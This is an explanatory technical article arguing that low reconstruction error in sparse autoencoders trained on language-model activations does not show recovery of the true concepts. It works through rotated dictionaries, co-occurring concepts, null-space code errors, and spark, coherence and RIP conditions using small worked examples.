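# Why good reconstruction does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found the true concepts

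## What would it mean for a sparse autoencoder to recover true concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to copy the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of the larger network computes a long list of numbers, and the SAE takes in one such list and outputs an approximation of it. The SAE's hidden layer has many more units than the list has entries, but only a few of them may be active at once. Each active unit adds its own fixed direction to the output, so the approximation is a sum of a few directions out of thousands or even millions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, then read the texts on which a given unit is active. These texts often have something obvious in common, such as being in Arabic script or citing court cases.

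One might then claim that "Arabic script" is one of the variables the language model itself computes with, and that the SAE has found it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, stated this hope as a precise goal. They supposed that every list of numbers is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features", and aimed to learn a set of directions in which each of those features has a close match. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why a good copy looks like evidence of success. When only a few units may be active, any misalignment between the learned and the true directions should badly damage the copy. This reasoning is plausible but not a proof, and the same paper reports SAEs that explained 71% of the variance in artificial data while missing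 most of the features used to generate it. Whether a good copy shows recovery depends heavily on what "recovery" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a language model, the input is a token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it. For example, each activation in Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, has 512 numbers.

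The individual entries of this vector, the neurons, are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In some parts of a network, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that multiplying a model's word embeddings by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to them by M⁻¹, gives an identical model with totally different coordinates.

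The usual way around this is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, not necessarily aligned with any neuron, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Only this sum is linear. Whether a sentence is legal text is presumably a complicated function of its words, but once the network has computed the answer, it adds it to the activation along a fixed direction.

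A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) note in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In superposition, a network uses such overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because reading off one concept also picks up a bit of every active concept that overlaps with it. Such interference is rare if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

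In the smallest case, two concepts share a single dimension, one pointing left and the other right. As long as the two seldom occur together, we can tell which concept is present from the sign of the number and how strongly from its size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a readout that treats the two sides separately recovers both values almost perfectly as the concepts become sparser, whereas the best linear readout explains only half of the variance. Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement emerge when they trained small networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions. With dense features, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. With sparse features, they fit in more, but the features overlapped. The researchers also warned that it is very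 unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

All this gives the model that most work on SAEs assumes, openly or not:

x = D∗z∗

Here x is the activation. D∗ is a matrix whose columns are the concepts' directions, one per concept, and under superposition it has more columns than rows. The vector z∗ holds the concepts' values on this input; it is mostly zeros and has no negative entries. Both D∗ and z∗ are unknown. A language model may not have such a D∗, or may have more than one, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. But to argue that good reconstruction shows a sparse autoencoder has found the true concepts, we need to specify what its learned concepts should match, and this equation does so.

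### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The equation is much older than language models. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it for natural images, looking for a set of patterns from which any image patch could be built with only a few at a time. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recounts that their result offered an explanation for the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual system. Their method, sparse coding, alternates between two steps. One holds the dictionary of patterns fixed and solves an optimisation problem for each image to find its sparse coefficients. The other holds the coefficients fixed and improves the dictionary.

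Finding the coefficients means recovering a long vector from a short one, which sparsity can make possible. According to compressed sensing theory, if the dictionary is known and sufficiently well behaved, roughly K log(N/K) measurements are enough to determine a vector of length N with at most K non-zero entries. With a language model, the dictionary is also unknown, which makes the problem considerably harder.

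Researchers had applied sparse dictionary learning to language models by 2021, but the current wave of work began in response to the superposition paper of 2022. In the autumn of 2023, two groups published SAEs trained on language models. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues worked on the Pythia models. A year later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4.

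Bricken and colleagues tried several classical sparse coding methods but preferred the SAE for two reasons. It scales to very large datasets, and the classical methods might be "too strong", meaning they could extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is about as powerful as one layer of the model, so they think the model can probably extract whatever the SAE can.

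The computation runs as follows. An encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation, multiplies the result by a learned matrix W and adds a second offset c. This produces one number for each hidden unit, or latent. A sparsifier σ then sets most of these numbers to zero, and the vector that remains is the code, z:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

A linear decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

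x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the atoms, and D is the dictionary. Each active latent adds its atom to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's value. The support of an input's code is the set of latents that are non-zero on that input. People usually call a latent a "feature" once they have interpreted it.

SAEs differ mostly in the sparsifier. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, with a training penalty to keep the number of active latents low. The TopK rule that Gao and colleagues adopted fixes this number, L0, directly by keeping the k largest values on each input and discarding the rest. BatchTopK keeps the Bk largest values across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, it uses an estimated threshold instead of selecting across a batch. JumpReLU learns its thresholds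 during training and keeps only the values that exceed them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compares these rules and several others, and notes that each makes different assumptions about inputs, geometry and how often features occur.

Training adjusts W, D and the offsets to make a loss small. For a ReLU SAE the loss on one activation is

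‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the copy. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Gao and colleagues' TopK loss has no penalty because the sparsifier already enforces sparsity. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a general form for most variants, the sum of squared error, a sparsity penalty and an optional auxiliary term. Gao and colleagues' auxiliary term trains latents that have stopped firing to model the copy's remaining error, which brings them back into use.

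None of these terms contains z∗, and none contains D∗ either. The squared error compares x with x̂. The penalty looks at the size of z, the SAE's own code, without reference to what the code ought to have been. One can of course put the true concepts in by hand, by substituting D∗z∗ for x, and the squared error then becomes

‖D∗z∗ − x̂‖²

where x̂ also depends on the concepts only through the activation. But D∗ and z∗ now appear solely as a product. Any other dictionary and codes with the same product would have generated the same activations, and therefore the same loss, for every setting of the SAE's weights. So if training does lead to the true concepts, the sparsity rule and the way the data happen to be distributed must have singled them out. Lamsiyah and colleagues put it drily: the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and recovering a specified structure "is a separate endpoint".

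### Four targets and their scores

The least demanding target is low reconstruction error. This is usually measured by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the mean activation scores 0. Explained variance is popular largely because computing it requires only the activations and the SAE.

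Dictionary recovery means that the learned atoms point in the true concept directions. Measuring it requires the true directions D∗, so researchers can do so only when they made the data themselves or have an independent estimate of those directions. The standard procedure finds the atom with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and counts the concept as recovered if the similarity is above a threshold. The threshold varies between papers, with both 0.8 and 0.9 in use. This procedure can match two concepts to the same atom, so a stricter version first pairs concepts and atoms one to one.

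Code recovery is about whether, on each input, a concept's latent is active when the concept is present, and in proportion to it. O'Neill and colleagues measure this with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They compute the correlation across inputs between every latent and every true concept, choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and average the absolute correlations of the matched pairs. A score of 1 means that every concept has a latent that rises and falls exactly with it. They also apply the formula to dictionary vectors, so a published MCC may not measure code recovery. The survey by Shi and colleagues has a stricter measure, the share of a concept's variance that the readout reproduces. A latent that always shows half the true value has a correlation of 1 with its concept but scores below 1 on this measure.

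A sparse autoencoder can learn the right directions and still produce the wrong codes, because the encoder has its own weights and can leave a latent inactive when it should fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* documents latents that count as recovered by their direction but do not activate when their feature occurs.

Most readers care instead about whether a latent matches a concept that a person would recognise. Bricken and colleagues compared one latent with an estimate of how likely each token was to be Arabic script, and found a correlation of 0.74. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Cunningham and colleagues automated the comparison for thousands of latents at a time. A language model writes a description of a latent from texts on which it is active, then uses that description to predict the latent's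 values on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual values is the interpretability score. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Both tests compare a latent with a human idea rather than with z∗, because nobody has z∗ for a real language model.

### The scores on a small example

Suppose there are two concepts, "French" and "legal", and each activation is a vector of two numbers. The French direction is (1, 0) and the legal direction is (0, 1), so there is no superposition, which should make the task easy. A text can be neither French nor legal, only French, only legal, or both, and these four kinds are equally common. Take an SAE with three latents whose atoms are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each divided by √2 to give it length one. The encoder uses the same three directions, followed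 by ReLU, with all offsets at zero.

| Text | Activation x | True code z∗ (French, legal) | Learned code z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| French only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Legal only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| French and legal | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0, 0) |

The reconstruction is exact in every row, so the explained variance is 1. For example, for French-only text, 0.71 times the atom (0.71, 0.71) plus 0.71 times the atom (0.71, −0.71) gives (1, 0).

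The dictionary does worse. The nearest atom to either concept is 45 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so neither concept reaches a threshold of 0.8. In the codes, the (1, 1) latent has a correlation of 0.71 with both "French" and "legal", because it adds the two together. The other two latents each have a correlation of 0.58 in absolute value with either concept. The best one-to-one pairing matches the (1, 1) latent to one concept and one of the other latents to the other concept, which gives an MCC of 0.64.

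The (1, −1) latent would pass an interpretability test even though "French but not legal" is not one of the variables that produced the activations in this example. The latent is active on French text that is not legal and on nothing else, and that description would predict its values perfectly.

Training would not necessarily recover the true directions. Under TopK with k = 2, this SAE and one with the true directions both have a loss of exactly zero. An L1 penalty slightly favors the true dictionary, whose latents sum to 1.00 on average, compared with 1.06 for the mixed one. But if French legal texts become as common as non-legal French texts and non-French legal texts combined, the mixed dictionary has the lower penalty.

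### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

No method could recover D∗ and z∗ exactly, so this shouldn't count against SAEs. The order and scale of the latents are arbitrary. Latent 7 could just as well have been latent 12, and doubling the length of an atom while halving its latent leaves their joint contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. The latent still fires on the same inputs and ranks them in the same order, so its interpretation stays the same. This is why the scores include a matching step, which accounts for order, and use cosine similarity and correlation, which ignore scale. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats extra latents that are always zero as harmless, because the number of true features is unknown and the dictionary may be too large.

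Scale still requires some care in practice. A ReLU SAE could reduce its L1 penalty without worsening its reconstruction by lengthening its atoms and shrinking its latents, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of the atoms to prevent this. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that increasing a latent by one unit need not mean the same thing in two different dictionaries.

Reordering or rescaling cannot turn latents that mix concepts into the true concepts. In the example, no single latent shows whether a text is French, because the (1, 1) latent also fires on English contracts and the (1, −1) latent is silent on French contracts. Switching off the (1, 1) latent would remove some "French" and some "legal" together. Someone who studied this SAE would therefore misunderstand what produced the activations, however accurately it reconstructed them.

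A dictionary and its codes are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to the harmless changes. In interpretability, identifiability often means recovering the true concepts that generated the data, which nobody can check without already having those concepts. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a weaker, testable definition, which requires two SAEs trained independently with unlimited data to learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. They regard this as a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts, since two SAEs that differ by more than this cannot both have recovered them.

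Identifiability always depends on the assumptions. If the SAE has three latents and the only requirement is exact reconstruction from at most two active latents, the example is not identifiable, because both the true and the mixed dictionary qualify. If the SAE has only two latents and we choose the dictionary that reconstructs exactly with the fewest active latents on average, the French and legal directions are the only solution, up to order and scale. With a third latent, however, the same rule selects a dictionary with a separate atom for texts that are both French and legal, and the "French" and "legal" latents no longer activate on those texts. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, and for a language model nobody knows how many concepts there are to match.

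## Why is reconstruction alone not enough?

Take any invertible matrix M with one row and one column per concept. Multiplying by M⁻¹ and then by M leaves every vector unchanged, so

D∗z∗ = (D∗M)(M⁻¹z∗)

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary D∗M and code M⁻¹z∗ give the same activation on every input as D∗ and z∗. If M only reorders or rescales coordinates, the difference is harmless. Almost any other M mixes concepts, so that each new atom combines several true directions and each new latent combines several true values. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes that x = D∗z∗ does not determine the concepts on its own. Reading a code as the concepts' values requires an "additional selection principle" to choose among the many solutions that fit.

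Superposition is not to blame, since the problem already arises with two concepts in two dimensions. Let a text be French to degree a and legal to degree b, both zero or positive, so that its activation is (a, b). If M turns the axes by 45 degrees, the new atoms are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and the new code is

((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2)

The first number measures the total French and legal content, and the second measures how far the legal content exceeds the French. Together they determine (a, b) exactly. An SAE with ReLU latents cannot output this code when a is larger than b, because the second number is then negative. Adding a third latent, whose atom points in the opposite direction to the second's, lets the SAE represent these negative values.

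The same trick works in any number of dimensions, and it shows that perfect reconstruction means little without sparsity. If we choose N random directions at right angles to each other and give the SAE one latent for each direction and one for its opposite, it can reconstruct every possible activation of N numbers exactly. For the 512-number activations of Pythia-70M, this takes 1,024 latents, of which at most 512 are active at once. The explained variance is 1, even though we chose the directions without looking at the data.

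### What sparsity rules out

An SAE selects among possible sets of directions through sparsity, which means it may use only a few latents for each input. With a limit of, say, 32 active latents, the random directions above no longer reconstruct the input well. In favorable circumstances, sparsity does much more than rule out random directions.

Suppose that the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are concepts, that every concept sometimes occurs alone, and that the new code M⁻¹z∗ never has more non-zero entries than the true code z∗ on the same input. When only concept i is present, z∗ has a single non-zero entry, so M⁻¹z∗ is a multiple of the i-th column of M⁻¹. That column can therefore have only one non-zero entry. The same holds for every column, so M only reorders and rescales the concepts. These conditions rule out the 45-degree rotation because it uses two latents instead of one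 on purely French text.

This is probably the best argument for the intuition that a sparse and accurate copy must have found the right directions, but it holds only if all of its conditions are met. For a language model, the number of latents is a guess, and the sparsity rule would have to compare the learned code with the true one, which is not available. Some concepts may never occur alone. The argument also covers only codes that are linear functions of the true values, but an SAE's sparsifier makes its codes non-linear.

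### A wrong dictionary within the budget

The three-latent SAE from the previous section exploits several of these gaps. Its atoms are (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and for a text (a, b) its latents are

(a + b)/√2, max(0, (a − b)/√2), max(0, (b − a)/√2)

The reconstruction is exact for all non-negative a and b, not just the zeros and ones tried earlier. If a is at least b, the third latent is zero and the other two contribute (a + b)/2 · (1, 1) + (a − b)/2 · (1, −1), which equals (a, b). If b is larger, the second latent is zero and the third is active instead.

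| Text | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, rotated dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Only one concept present | 1 | 2 |
| Both present, unequal strengths | 2 | 2 |
| Both present, equal strengths | 2 | 1 |

The rotated dictionary never needs more than two latents, so a budget of L0 = 2 does not exclude it. A smaller budget would not work, because the true dictionary needs two latents to reconstruct some texts. If strengths vary continuously, exact ties almost never happen, and the true dictionary uses fewer latents on average than the rotated one. But TopK only limits the number of active latents, so using fewer than the limit does not lower the loss.

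In the earlier example, an L1 penalty can favor either dictionary, depending on the relative strengths of the concepts. The activations of the true latents add up to a + b, and those of the rotated latents add up to √2 times the larger of a and b. The penalty therefore favors the rotated dictionary on any text where the weaker concept is more than about 41% as strong as the stronger one.

### When zero loss has many solutions

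Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study this problem for any number of concepts. They assume that activations really are sparse, non-negative sums of concept directions, and that each concept is absent from at least a share S of inputs. When S is very close to 1, inputs with two or more concepts become so rare that the loss nearly reduces to a sum over concepts, each tested alone:

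Σᵢ Mᵢ ‖dᵢ − Dσ(Wdᵢ)‖²

Here dᵢ is the direction of concept i, W is the encoder matrix, D is the learned dictionary and the offsets are zero. The weight Mᵢ reflects how often the concept occurs alone and how strong it is. Every term is a square with a positive weight, so the sum is zero if and only if

dᵢ = Dσ(Wdᵢ) for every concept i

If we encode a concept's direction dᵢ and decode the result, we must get the same direction back. This condition doesn't require any atom to equal dᵢ, because several atoms may add up to it.

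Tang and colleagues point out that this system of equations is underdetermined when there are more latents than concepts. With the encoder fixed, each row of D has one unknown per latent and one equation per concept, so if any decoder works, infinitely many do. Some of this freedom is harmless, since a latent that never activates can have any atom. But the encoder can also vary, and for any W that gives the concepts linearly independent codes, we can solve for a decoder that satisfies every equation. Such codes are easy to get when there are plenty of latents, and they don't require any latent to stand for a single concept.

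Tang and colleagues make the stronger claim that some zero-loss solutions recover no true concept at all. Their evidence is an example from synthetic data with four known directions, where the loss is close to zero but the learned directions align with none of the four. This example does not prove the claim, but the rotated dictionary above proves it for two concepts, because it reconstructs (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly and none of its atoms is a concept.

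The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The gap between the real loss and the simplified one is at most n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of concepts, 1 − S is the probability that a given concept is present, and C is the largest squared error on any input. Tang and colleagues require 1 − S to be at most 1/n. At that limit the bound equals C, which is uninformative because the average error can never exceed C anyway. The approximation becomes useful only when concepts are much rarer. Their own synthetic benchmark has 1,000 concepts, each present on 1% of inputs, so about ten are present at once. The theorem does not apply to this benchmark because it requires each concept to be present on at most 0.1% of inputs.

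They also assume that concepts occur independently. If they do, two given concepts appear together on at most (1 − S)² of inputs, which is a tiny share. If concepts are correlated, that share can be as high as 1 − S, and inputs with several concepts can no longer be ignored. Tang and colleagues list both assumptions among their limitations.

Extreme sparsity makes it easier for wrong solutions to reconstruct the data, because it excludes inputs with several concepts, each of which would impose a further equation. An SAE that reconstructs each concept alone might fail on a combination, so some wrong solutions in the theorem would presumably fail to reconstruct realistic data. The rotated dictionary would still succeed, since it reconstructs every combination.

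In another respect, extreme sparsity helps the SAE. If concepts only ever occur one at a time and only one latent may be active, zero loss requires each dᵢ to be a positive multiple of a single atom. Every concept then has an atom pointing exactly in its direction, so zero loss does imply dictionary recovery. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves a related result without limiting the SAE to one active latent. If sparsity approaches its extreme, no two concept directions have a positive overlap, and there are enough latents, then the true directions are an optimal solution, though not necessarily the only one. The French and legal directions meet these conditions, but with ReLU latents the rotated dictionary also has zero error. The paper treats uniqueness in a separate theorem.

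Training may find the true solution even when wrong ones exist. On the benchmark with about ten concepts per input, Tang and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered all 1,000 concepts with k = 32, 93.9% with k = 64 and 86.7% with k = 128. Recovery got worse as k increased, even though a larger k makes reconstruction easier. Their ReLU SAEs recovered none of the concepts at a similarity threshold of 0.95. These scores compare the concepts with the encoder's directions rather than the atoms, so they don't quite measure dictionary recovery in the sense used here. They still suggest that the sparsity rule matters a lot, and that TopK can work on clean, independent data even when k is about three times the true number of active concepts.

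### Concepts that always occur together

No choice of budget helps if two concepts never come apart. Imagine a collection of texts in which every French text is legal, every legal text is French, and the legal concept is always c times as strong as the French one. If their directions are d₁ and d₂, their joint contribution to an activation is

a·d₁ + ca·d₂ = a(d₁ + c·d₂)

The activations contain only the combined direction d₁ + c·d₂. We could split it into two vectors in infinitely many ways, and every split predicts the same data. A single latent for "French legal text" reconstructs the activations perfectly and is sparser than separate latents for the two true concepts. No objective that depends only on the activations can separate the two concepts, however much data there is.

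If the two concepts always occur together but their relative strength varies, the activations spread out over a plane. Counting active latents still doesn't identify the true pair of atoms, because every pair that reconstructs the activations uses two latents on every text. A pair can do this if, and only if, all the activations lie between its two atoms. Among these pairs, an L1 penalty prefers the one with the smallest angle between its atoms. That is the true pair only if each concept sometimes occurs almost without the other.

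This is why proofs of identifiability include conditions on which concepts occur together. Nelson and colleagues require that, for every atom, two randomly chosen inputs have a positive probability of sharing only that atom. If the concepts "French" and "legal" always occur together, two inputs share either both or neither, so the condition fails.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same obstacle for a method that has more information than an ordinary SAE. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown set of concepts, and under suitable conditions they provably recover the concepts that vary. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method does not recover the two separately, because that requires observing one change without the other.

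### Older impossibility results

Researchers faced a more severe version of this problem before SAEs existed. Nonlinear independent component analysis tries to recover statistically independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. Disentanglement research has a similar aim, and usually tries to train a neural network to devote one hidden unit to each factor behind an image, such as an object's color or position. Joshi and colleagues write that neither problem can be solved without supervision unless one assumes additional structure, citing Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) for the first and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the second.

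Suppose two independent variables are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can stretch each one so that it follows the same bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The two new variables are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones. A flexible decoder can reverse these steps and produce the same observations from the new pair, so we can't identify the real pair from the fit to the data or the independence of the variables.

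If two explanations imply the same data, a better fit cannot show which one is correct, and this applies to SAEs too. Nelson and colleagues also note that in practice, SAEs trained twice on the same data can end up with different dictionaries and codes, much as disentanglement methods do.

The construction doesn't carry over to SAEs, because an SAE's decoder is linear and cannot undo the stretching. In a linear mixture with no more variables than measurements, independence is enough to recover the variables up to order and scale, provided at most one of them follows a bell curve. But superposition means there are more variables than measurements, and the usual SAE loss doesn't reward independence. An SAE has to rely instead on sparsity and on the assumption that the network encodes its concepts linearly. If that assumption is false, having a linear decoder doesn't prevent the SAE from learning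 the wrong concepts.

In principle, sparsity can be enough to identify the true concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results that a linear dictionary is identifiable from sufficiently sparse and diverse data, but caution that these guarantees are only as useful as the optimisation procedure that realises them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version of this result for an unknown number of concepts, which can exceed the number of dimensions. Its conditions include a limit on how many concepts any input contains and nearly perpendicular concept directions. The procedure identifies essentially the minimal set of features that accounts for the data. Favouring the minimal set would rule out the rotated dictionary, which uses three atoms where two are enough. Ordinary SAE training does not favour it, because using fewer atoms does not lower the loss.

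## Can the codes be wrong when the dictionary is right?

The codes can be wrong even if the SAE has learned the true dictionary, so that D = D∗, and reconstructs every activation exactly. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* states that recovery of the concepts' values "is not guaranteed" in this ideal case. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also treat finding the dictionary and finding the codes as separate problems, since several codes may fit the same activation even when we know the dictionary.

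A short calculation shows where the error can hide. The true code satisfies Dz∗ = x, and exact reconstruction means that Dz = x as well. Subtracting one from the other gives

D(z − z∗) = 0

The error z − z∗ therefore lies in the null space of D, the set of vectors that D maps to zero. Adding any of these vectors to the true code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Under superposition the null space is large, because it has at least one dimension for every atom beyond the number of activation dimensions. For example, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, so the null space of each dictionary has at least 4,096 − 768 = 3,328 dimensions.

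Almost all of the resulting codes are not sparse enough for an SAE, because nearly every latent in them is non-zero. The risk comes from the few null-space vectors, if any, that produce another sparse code when added to the true one.

### Two codes for one activation

Suppose a network represents three concepts, "French", "legal" and "Quebec", in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The diagonal atom was the SAE's mistake in the earlier example, but here it is the direction of a true concept, "Quebec".

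A contract written in Paris is French and legal but has nothing to do with Quebec, so its true code is (1, 1, 0) and its activation is (1, 1). The code (0, 0, √2) gives the same activation. An SAE with a perfect dictionary can output this code and make no reconstruction error, even though its only active latent is "Quebec".

The two codes differ by a multiple of (1, 1, −√2), which spans the null space. Moving along it gives a whole family of exact codes,

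(1 − t, 1 − t, √2·t) for t between 0 and 1

with the true code at t = 0 and the false one at t = 1. Sparsity favors the false end. The false code has one active latent instead of two, and its L1 penalty is proportional to 1.41 instead of 2. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has zero loss with either code, and with k = 1 only the false code fits.

To see how this affects the scores, suppose four kinds of text are equally common and the SAE always outputs the sparsest exact code.

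| Text | Activation | True code (French, legal, Quebec) | Sparsest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Legal only | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| French and legal | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.41) |
| Quebec only | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.41) | (0, 0, 1.41) |

The explained variance is 1, and every atom has a cosine similarity of 1 with its concept, but the MCC of the codes is 0.58.

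A better encoder would not help with this dataset, since the last two kinds of text have identical activations. Any later computation that reads only this activation could not distinguish them either, so training should discourage this arrangement when the network needs the distinction. But if the fourth kind of text never occurs, (1, 1) always means "French and legal", and the arrangement does not hurt the network's performance. The sparsest code is still the false one, and the SAE's loss would not correct it.

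### When only one sparse code fits

If two different codes each have at most k active latents, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries. If both codes give the same activation, the atoms at those entries, weighted by the entries, sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent. Therefore, if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, no activation has two different codes with k or fewer active latents.

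This condition has a standard form that goes back to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, and codes with at most k active latents are unique if

spark(D) > 2k

In the Quebec example, no two atoms are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. The condition therefore holds for k = 1 but fails for the Paris contract, which has two active concepts (k = 2).

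*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a version that needs only the code one has found. If an exact code has fewer than spark(D)/2 active latents, it is the sparsest exact code. The paper calls this surprising because finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, and for such problems one can usually check only that no small change improves the answer.

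However, the theorem shows only that a code is the sparsest one, not that it is the true one. The false code (0, 0, √2) has one active latent, which is less than 3/2, so it meets the theorem's condition and is the sparsest code for the activation (1, 1). To conclude that the sparsest code is also the true one, we would have to know that the true code is sparse enough, and nobody knows how many concepts are active in a language model on a given token.

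Bruckstein and colleagues note that if a dictionary's entries are independent random numbers, for instance from a bell curve, its spark is as large as possible, one more than the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions the spark is then 769, so no two different codes with 384 or fewer active latents give the same activation. If an SAE with such a dictionary reconstructed an activation exactly with 40 latents, any other exact code would need at least 769 − 40 = 729 active latents. The exact reconstruction would therefore be very strong evidence that the code is right.

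Nobody can compute the spark of a learned dictionary of this size, because there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 80 atoms out of 4,096. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms, is much easier to compute. It requires comparing only the 8.4 million pairs, and it gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose m atoms of length one cancel, and look at the atom with the largest weight. The other m − 1 atoms have to cancel it, and each of them can contribute at most μ times that weight in its direction, where μ is the coherence. They can only succeed if (m − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, a bound that *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) also gives, and codes with k active latents are unique if

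k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

*Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) derives both this coherence condition and the spark condition as special cases of a more general result. In the Quebec example μ is 0.71, so k must be below 1.2. Only k = 1 is safe under the coherence condition, which is the same limit the spark condition gives.

### Nearly exact reconstruction

Real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, so they can produce a wrong code even when only one code is exact. Suppose the activations in the Quebec example have a third dimension, and the Quebec atom tilts slightly into it, along (1, 1, 0.01). The three atoms are now linearly independent, so the Paris contract has only one exact code, the true one. But the Quebec latent alone can still reconstruct the contract's activation, (1, 1, 0), as (1, 1, 0.01). The squared error is 0.005% of the activation's squared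 length, too small to notice in an explained variance of 0.9 or even 0.99.

What we need is a dictionary in which atoms cannot even come close to cancelling. The restricted isometry property (RIP) expresses this. A dictionary has the RIP of order 2k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries. A small δ means that the dictionary nearly preserves the length of each such vector. As long as δ is below 1, none of them except zero itself can end up at zero. The order is 2k instead of k for the same reason as before: v will be the difference between two codes.

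The bound on the code error follows in two steps. If the activation is exactly Dz∗ and the reconstruction is Dz, then x̂ − x = D(z − z∗). If both codes have at most k active latents, we can put v = z − z∗ into the left-hand inequality, which gives (1 − δ)‖z − z∗‖² ≤ ‖x̂ − x‖², or

‖z − z∗‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − x‖ / √(1 − δ)

In the tilted example, √(1 − δ) is 0.005. The false code has a reconstruction error of 0.01, so the bound allows a code error of 2, and the actual distance between the two codes is also 2. The dictionary is so badly conditioned that a completely wrong code can have a tiny reconstruction error.

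When the reconstruction error is zero and δ is below 1, the right-hand side is zero and the code must be correct. Exact reconstruction therefore implies code recovery if the SAE has the true dictionary, the activations are sums of its atoms, the dictionary has the RIP, and both codes are sparse enough. This supports treating good reconstruction as evidence. For the codes to be wrong when the dictionary is right and reconstruction is exact, one of the other conditions must fail. For example, either code may not be sparse enough. If the SAE uses 40 latents but 200 concepts are active, the bound requires the RIP at order 240, rather than the order 80 that would apply if only 40 concepts were active.

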